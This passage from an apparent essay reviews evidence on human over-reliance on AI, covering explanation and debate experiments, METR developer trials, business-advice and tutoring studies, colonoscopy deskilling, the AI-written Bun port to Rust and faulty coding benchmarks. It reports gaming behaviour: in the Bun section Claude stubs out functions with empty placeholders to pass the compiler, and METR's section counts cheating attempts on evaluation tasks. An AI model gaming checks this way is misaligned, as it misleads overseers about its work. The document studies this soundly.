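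If the AI were more reliable and people kept catching the same share of errors, the explanations would give better overall accuracy than the whole article whenever fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong. With 5 wrong answers in 100, people with explanations would judge about 95 correctly and people with the article about 90. But accepting every answer would also give 95. People with explanations would still accept about 3 of the 5 wrong answers, compared with about 1 for people with the article, which matters if a single error could do serious harm.

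The article and the paragraphs worked as outside checks, whereas the explanation mostly added persuasion. Participants trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but it raised their trust in the AI whose answers it supported. Irons and colleagues relate this to automation research, which has found that automating the search for information often helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at detecting errors.

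For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, by 0.57 standard deviations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with a few extracted paragraphs, which may leave out what a reader needs to judge a summary. The participants were members of the public with little stake in the data, and professionals might accept explanations less readily.

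### Answering first and hedged answers

People can also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this gives limited protection. Every student in Jones and colleagues' experiments did so, yet without feedback the adviser still persuaded most of them on a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded fewer on a question they had confidently got right, so the first answer seems to protect people mainly when they already have good reason to believe it. Because every student answered first, the experiments cannot show how much doing so helped. The method also takes time, because people must work out each answer without help.

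A chatbot could instead say when it is unsure. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedging phrases lowered people's trust in an AI system and made the people more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 20 of the 30 wrong ones and 10 of the 70 right ones. Its unhedged answers are right 86% of the time and its hedged answers 33% of the time, so a user knows which ones to check. If it hedges on every answer, she may become less confident overall but won't learn which answers to doubt. If raters prefer confident answers, training on their approval could make useful hedges rarer.

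### Opposing advisers

A second adviser helps little if it tends to defend the first. The AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment were much like such an adviser, since participants expected a separate check but mostly got a justification. An adviser that argues for the opposite answer should be more useful, because it has a reason to mention what the first left out.

Researchers have tested this idea as "debate", in which two sides argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. The last two studies used passages from the same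 collection as Wen and colleagues' reading task, and gave the debaters more information than they gave the judges.

Irons and colleagues also cite research on fact-checking in which a language model gave the case for and against each claim. They consider the approach promising but say it may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Reading both sides takes longer, and it helps only to the extent that the judge can tell which side has the better evidence. If both sides can invent evidence freely and the judge cannot look anything up, she may reasonably remain undecided.

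### Asking one chatbot for several perspectives

Van Aswegen's advice to keep oracle use bounded, plural and owned combines several of these ideas. Van Aswegen also recommends separating facts from interpretations and value claims. The experiments support some parts of this advice better than others.

Asking a chatbot for several perspectives resembles a debate, but one chatbot writes all of them. In a debate about a reading question, one side also defends the right answer, whereas a chatbot asked for three views of a job offer may leave out the most important consideration. In Batista and Griffiths's number task, people who saw examples chosen to contradict their rules became less confident, but they found the true rule less often than people who saw random examples. Counterarguments may therefore reduce overconfidence more than they help people find the right answer, though that would still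 improve calibration for someone who had been too sure.

Treating the answer as exploration is a kind of reminder, and reminders may not do much. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct, and most of the unsure students followed it anyway. A person who sets the limit herself might take it more seriously, but those experiments did not test that. She would also find it hard to verify that the decision was still her own, since she can feel that she has weighed an answer carefully even when the chatbot supplied all the arguments.

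There is better evidence for separating out the factual claims, if the person then checks them against a source, as the programmer could with the two pension schemes. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch more errors than asking a chatbot to explain why its comparison was right.

None of these experiments tested van Aswegen's conditions together. Researchers could do so by asking people to make forecasts, assigning some to an ordinary chatbot conversation and others to one that follows all three conditions, then comparing their stated probabilities with what happened. They could include the programmer's chance of promotion in such a trial, but they could not score a judgement about whether promotion is worth less time with her family.

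## Trials in work and study

Laboratory experiments last minutes and use questions chosen by researchers. In ordinary work and study, a test suite, a customer or an examiner checks what people produce. Several field studies have followed people using AI under these conditions. Researchers can then compare people's beliefs about the AI's help with its actual effect, or test what people can do after the AI is taken away. The language models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the effect sizes may no longer hold.

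### Developers who felt faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average.

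Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether she could use AI. If she could, she was free to use any AI tool or none. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards she submitted the code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it. She also recorded how long she had worked.

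| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 48. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so even its most favourable end is a slowdown, although the developers believed AI had sped them up.

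The checks on the code seem to have worked. The projects had strict standards, and developers submitted code of similar quality with and without AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. This was clearly tool use, but it left them with a false belief about speed, because tests and reviewers do not measure how long the work would have taken without AI.

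The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Einhorn and Hogarth's employer has the same problem, because she cannot see how the applicants she rejected would have performed.

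Each developer could have compared the average times in her own records, but she did only about 15 tasks. If the lengths of her tasks typically vary by a factor of two, chance alone would make the averages for the two groups of tasks differ by about 40%, which would hide a slowdown of 19%.

Without a measurement, the developers may have judged their speed by how the work felt. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel faster, though the trial did not test this explanation.

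Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which the AI handled poorly. People starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code could have saved a lot of time. The trial was also small, and the developers timed themselves. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the slowdown would have been 34% if the researchers had not corrected for this.

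### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents that can work unsupervised for some time. It involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

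METR does not consider these figures reliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

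Selection of this kind can hide most of a benefit. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of her time on each of eight tasks and 90% on each of two others, all of the same length. It saves her 22% overall, but a trial will measure only 5% if she keeps those two out of it. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, which may have added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

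METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates probably understate the benefit. If so, the developers' belief that AI makes them faster may have become true, though because the tools improved rather than because the developers had found a better way to measure their speed. Some participants reported very large gains, but METR points out that such estimates proved unreliable in the first trial.

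The follow-up also shows how a belief can keep people from testing it. Developers who are sure that AI saves them time see working without it as a waste of time, so they avoid the comparison that could prove them wrong. Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter had a similar reason not to give bad service to the customers he expected to tip well.

### Business advice in Kenya

A programmer can test AI-written code within minutes, but a shopkeeper who follows an AI's business advice must wait to see how it affects sales. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners free access to a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp and gave the rest guides to running a small business. The trial ran between May and November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps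 the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit, but the effect differed with how well a business had been doing before the trial. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made businesses that had been below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.07 in the working paper.

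Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice. A statistical model trained on their messages could not predict which group an owner belonged to. The adviser usually answered with three to five suggestions, and owners received just under 24 on average over the trial, so they had to decide which to try.

Otis and colleagues compared how the owners described the changes they had made. Among owners of weaker businesses, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or adding a new detergent at a car wash. This exploratory analysis suggests that the owners of stronger businesses were better at choosing advice that suited their business, but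 it cannot rule out that they were better at carrying out the advice.

Sales are an outside check on such choices, but a slow and noisy one. Suppose an owner's weekly sales typically vary by 40% around their average because of factors such as the weather and school holidays. To detect a lasting 10% drop with reasonable confidence, she would need about 128 weeks of sales before the change and as many after it, or about five years in total. Even if her sales varied by only 20%, she would need 32 weeks on each side. Even with a control group, Otis and colleagues needed hundreds of businesses, three surveys before the trial and four after it to find the effect.

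A shop can also look healthier while making less profit. Suppose an owner buys 100 items a week at 70 shillings each and sells them for 100. She cuts the price to 90 and sells 120. She has more customers and her revenue rises by 8%, but her profit falls from 3,000 shillings to 2,400. If she judges the advice by how busy the shop is, she will conclude that it worked.

The trial did not measure whether owners could tell good suggestions from bad ones afterwards. When describing changes to their businesses, some owners mentioned the adviser without being asked. Access to it raised the share who did so by about 11 percentage points among stronger businesses and about 2 points among weaker ones. Perhaps some owners of stronger businesses had noticed that it helped, but specific advice may just be easier to remember and to credit. The surveys ended two months after the owners got access, which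 left them little time to revise their opinions in light of sales. These are early results from a 2023 model and mostly first-time users.

### Practice and exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured what high-school pupils had learned in mathematics by removing the AI and setting an exam. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and included nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics course.

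Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

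These percentages are relative to the control group. If pupils without AI had earned 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, pupils with GPT Base would have earned about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor would have earned about 68 in practice but close to 30 in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. A pupil who copies a correct answer gets the same mark as one who works it out, so the practice marks still showed which answers were right but no longer showed who could solve the problems. The pupils may have been misled too, since Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Their error resembles the developers' belief about speed, since both groups had good evidence about their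 output and drew a conclusion about something it did not measure.

Newer evidence also supports this result, but it is less settled. The June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* has not yet been peer reviewed. FutureEd describes it as part of a growing body of evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking that learning requires.

AI can also help people study. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject either with traditional materials or with help from a language model. The model improved task performance on average, but some people gained much more than others. Skill at working with AI predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

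### Programmers learning a new library

How people use an AI assistant may therefore matter more than whether they have one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

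The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). People with AI were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The average combines results that differed widely between ways of using the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

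| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
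| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%.

All of these people could run their code at any time to see whether it worked, so they had the same outside check. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code got plenty of feedback, yet they scored lowest and took longest. Those who asked only about concepts also met many errors, but worked out the causes themselves.

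Errors may also explain part of the gap between the two main groups. The median person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median person with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. To fix these, people had to understand how the library works, which the quiz tested. Because the AI's code was correct, people who used it avoided many of these errors but missed some chances to learn.

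People could also learn without struggling with errors. The two highest scorers in the table let the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They differed from the people who handed over everything only in what they did after receiving the code.

These comparisons between patterns are much weaker than the comparison between the main groups. Each pattern contains two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the AI. Better programmers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. A trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the AI would be more convincing.

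The programmers seem to have had some idea of how little they had learned. Those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have revealed the gaps. Programmers on the job usually take no such quiz, and working code may reassure them even if they could not have written it themselves.

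The study lasted about an hour, so it cannot show what happens to skills over months. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, though Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says they also knew that a quiz would follow. Here too, some people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, about 35% of them in the first pilot study and about 25% in the second. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

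### Colonoscopists without AI

Experts could lose skills if they rely on AI for long enough. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

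After doctors got the AI system, the date of an examination determined whether they could use it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the periods of about three months before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%.

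A doctor gets poor feedback on this part of her work. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth she removed was an adenoma, but she does not learn at the time about the ones she missed, so her detection rate may fall without her noticing.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues list several such changes themselves:

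- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, and the doctors may have worked differently under the heavier load.
- The patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, who have more. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but unmeasured differences could still matter.
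- The drop was largest at a centre with an unusually high rate beforehand (39.7%). An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing has changed.

The study also had no comparison centre that never had AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining each bowel, which could have shown whether they were hurrying. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the drop matters for patients.

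Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a comment calling the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, a stronger claim than a before-and-after comparison can support. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in health care, told Scientific American only that the result suggests skilled professionals might get worse as they come to depend on AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, said more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

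Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off. That seems more likely than doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience forgetting within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Reduced motivation and focus might also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

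The figures also suggest a problem with trials that compare AI with unaided doctors. In the later period, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the earlier unaided rate had been higher than both. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial in which they switch between working with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

### Measuring speed and skill

These studies suggest that checking people's output corrects errors in it, but that people learn only what the check measures and what they work out for themselves. The developers learned from the code and its reviewers which suggestions to reject, but learned almost nothing about their own speed. A person who wants to know whether AI makes her faster or weakens her skills therefore needs a separate check.

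A developer who tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI would need about 250 tasks to detect a 19% slowdown reliably, assuming as before that task lengths vary by a factor of two. That is about as many as all 16 developers completed in METR's first trial. At two hours each, the tasks would take her three months of full-time work. A team could collect the same data in weeks by pooling its tasks, provided its members did not hold back the ones they wanted to use AI for. Larger differences would take far fewer tasks to detect.

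Skill is easier to check, since it takes only an occasional attempt without help. A pupil can try a few problems without the chatbot before deciding she understands the topic. A programmer can try to explain what AI-written code does, or find a bug in it, before asking the AI. Hospitals could measure their doctors' performance before introducing AI, introduce it at some centres before others, and keep testing all the doctors on days when it is switched off. If they chose at random which centres got AI first, they could separate its effect from that of other changes, such as a busier winter.

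## Records from software and mathematics

Programmers and mathematicians can get quicker, clearer and more independent feedback on AI output than most other AI users. If tool use keeps people calibrated anywhere, it should do so in these fields. Most of the evidence comes from records of what happened to code and proofs. These records can show whether checks caught errors, but they seldom include how confident people were beforehand, so we can rarely tell whether that confidence was justified.

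### Checks on code

A change to a program usually goes through several checks. The compiler runs first and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. The example in the table is a function that counts the days in a billing period.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Code that supplies a name where the function needs a date | A function that follows the rules but returns the wrong number of days |
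| Test suite | Wrong results in the cases that somebody wrote tests for | A case nobody thought of, such as a customer who joins on 29 February |
| Review by a colleague | A misunderstanding of how the firm bills its customers | Anything the colleague overlooks or has no time to read |
| Release to a few users | Failures on real data and unfamiliar machines | Problems that affect only one customer in 10,000 |
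| General use | Failures that annoy customers enough to complain | Bills that are slightly too low |

The later checks can catch errors that the earlier ones miss, but their feedback is slower and harder to interpret. A compiler error usually points to a line of code, while a complaint three months later may not show which change caused the problem.

Each check also applies only to what the earlier ones let through. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 changes, of which 30 are wrong. The compiler stops 10 of the wrong ones, the tests stop 15 and a reviewer stops 3. Users then receive 72 changes, of which 2 are wrong. A manager who hears only from users would think 97% of the chatbot's changes were right, when only 70% were. The mistake would matter if she then gave the chatbot work that nobody tests.

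### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Mistakes in handling memory had long caused crashes and leaks in Bun, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

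The port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, in which up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Copies of Claude first translated all 1,448 files, while other copies looked for errors in each translation. None of the code worked yet. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided up and fixed. Once the program could run, failures in Bun's test suite showed what still needed work. The suite compares actual and expected results more than a million times on each operating system. Two days after the suite first ran on the build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that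 the tests were actually running.

The tests were a strong check because they existed before the port and, being written in TypeScript, could run on both versions of Bun. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any of them to make the new version pass.

The AI reviewers were less independent, since they were copies of the model that had written the code. But each saw only the changes, without the reasoning behind them, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues missed more errors when an AI defended the answers, so it may matter a good deal whether a second AI is asked to find fault with an answer or to defend it.

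Sumner also had to check how Claude met its targets. When he asked it to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

One test failed because the Rust version of Bun used less space than the old version. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and was written to pass only if Bun returned an error, because the old version would run out of space. The Rust version read the file successfully. In software testing terms, the test was incomplete because it rejected correct behaviour, and somebody had to work out that the test was at fault.

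### Errors the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things the port had broken that worked in the old version, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler leaves the equivalent out of the version that goes to users, so the bug appeared only in the released version. In another case, Claude had left in a placeholder value, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some users' projects exceeded the lower limit.

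Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to relying on the tests at all. He asks why, if they were good enough to justify accepting a million new lines, they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's developers, so he is not neutral either. But his point is sound, because passing the old tests shows that the new version behaves correctly only in the cases they cover, and the old bugs were in other cases.

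However, Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which rules out many memory errors whether or not a test covers them. This protection is weaker in the roughly 4% of the new code marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for following some of the rules themselves. Kelley calls the new code unreviewed. Sumner says AI reviewers checked every line and that he read much of it side by side with the original, but he does not claim that any person read all of it.

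Users began to test the port in June, when Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its programming assistant. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change, which is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses but weaker evidence about the rest.

The stable release, Bun 1.4, reached a wider range of users. Sumner's notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list fixes for 202 issues, at least 12 of them described as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and Macs failed to find some addresses on private networks. Sumner does not say which regressions the port caused. Other work could have caused some of them, since Bun's announcement of version 1.4 also describes many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues.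 A port written by people would have had regressions too, but no such port exists for comparison.

Users had also found errors in the old version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs and pauses them when they are idle, found that Bun's pool of database connections could stop working after a pause. The pool still counted dead connections as live, so new requests waited forever without an error message. Few other users would have met this problem, but Prisma pauses programs constantly. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly.

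### What the checks leave to the model

The Bun port suggests that an AI system performs well where something checks its work and less reliably elsewhere. Regehr (2026) argues this more generally in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*. He calls every unchecked aspect of a program a "degree of freedom" and thinks current models cannot be trusted to handle such freedom well. He therefore recommends removing as much of it as possible with automatic checks, which he calls "executable oracles".

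Regehr's first example is a C compiler that Claude wrote. It passed a large and demanding test suite, but he reports that it had 34 bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. He believes tools that generate endless new test programs would have exposed these bugs. The compiler also contained elaborate code meant to make programs run faster, but this code had very little effect. The tests checked whether programs gave the right results but not how fast they ran.

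A second example shows how two checks can work better together. Compilers use small functions to work out which values a variable might hold. Such a function is sound if it never rules out a value that could occur, and precise if it rules out most of the others. A function that always returns "any value is possible" is sound but useless, while one that always returns "exactly seven" is very precise but usually wrong. Regehr gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tools that measured both properties, and it produced better functions than he had seen in a real compiler or in his own team's research. He had set no limit on length, and some of the functions became very long.

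Such opposing checks also make it harder for a model to score well without doing the work the score is meant to represent. Regehr has seen models do this in several ways, and says people can discover some of them only by watching the model work or inspecting the result.

He knows of no good automatic check for whether a program has a sensible overall structure, avoids needless complexity or will be easy to maintain. Automatic checks for security exist but miss many kinds of flaw. He concludes that AI-written code is generally unsuitable where these qualities matter.

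Regehr wrote in March 2026, before Claude Fable 5, and his evidence is a handful of cases and some informed guesses. But Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of his argument, since training a model against all of a problem's tests instead of the two simplest made its errors easier for people to catch. Sumner dealt with the problem of structure differently, by telling Claude to copy the old code's structure, which left it less freedom to choose badly.

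### More changes and fewer reviews

The Bun port was a single project with an unusually strong test suite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's code).

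Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al.'s preferred estimate of the effect of AI is a 1.46-fold increase, which excludes the effects of company-wide changes. This estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

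The company's main measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The review process, however, changed a great deal.

| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
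| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the share without a human reviewer rose from 11% to 32%, the number of pull requests without one rose roughly ninefold.

This makes the flat rates harder to interpret, because a merge rate is informative only if the standard for merging stays the same. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a steady reversal rate could mean that the code was as good as before or that fewer people were looking for faults. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden fall in quality, but they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

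Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers may have given all code less attention, though, because each had twice as many pull requests to handle.

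The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged pull requests from AI agents faster than those from people, perhaps because the agents' changes were narrower. But pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a person and an AI system wrote together closed without explicit review.

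*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", the developers with the strongest signs of automation. In projects that stayed active throughout, people reviewed about 40% of fleet operators' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024, so these developers' work was reviewed less often than other people's even before they had agents.

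Measures further from the code show smaller gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At 180%, developers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

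The extra code may still have been good. Each release may have contained more, and people may not want more software, however good it is. But a developer who judges AI by how much code she produces could reach a very different conclusion from one who counts new users, even if both have accurate figures.

### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Researchers often measure a model's programming ability by running tests on its code, so faulty tests can make the scores misleading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

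That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model could therefore solve every problem correctly and still lose marks. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model might do well because it had memorized what the tests required. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, but they need not cancel out, and a single score can't show how large either effect is. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

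A test can also pass work that should fail. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

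The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and tasks. METR did not consider the figures robust. It had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the upper figure should not be taken literally. People had to decide whether a pass recorded by the scoring program was legitimate.

A programmer whose tests reject good work or pass bad work could end up miscalibrated even if she is perfectly rational in adjusting her trust to their results.

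### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a check that leaves much less room for this kind of error. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions, the axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier results. A small core program does the final check. If that core is correct, the theorem as written follows from the assumptions as written, and nobody needs to trust the author or follow the argument. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, more than any test suite can check.

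The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no account can be overdrawn, and someone defines an account's balance in Lean as deposits minus withdrawals, using natural numbers. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that the balance is never below zero, even though an account with deposits of 3 and withdrawals of 5 is overdrawn.

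A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. When a theorem has a dozen conditions, it may be hard to see that no object satisfies them all. An author can also add an assumption that contains most of what the theorem was supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person has to check that list and the theorem's own conditions.

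A proof checker therefore reduces how much people have to judge for themselves. If the statement and new definitions take up 40 lines of a 2,000-line proof, a mathematician has to read only those 40 to know what has been proved, but they need careful reading. Someone who lets a model translate the theorem into Lean and accepts the translation because it looks right is using the model as an oracle for the one part that Lean cannot check.

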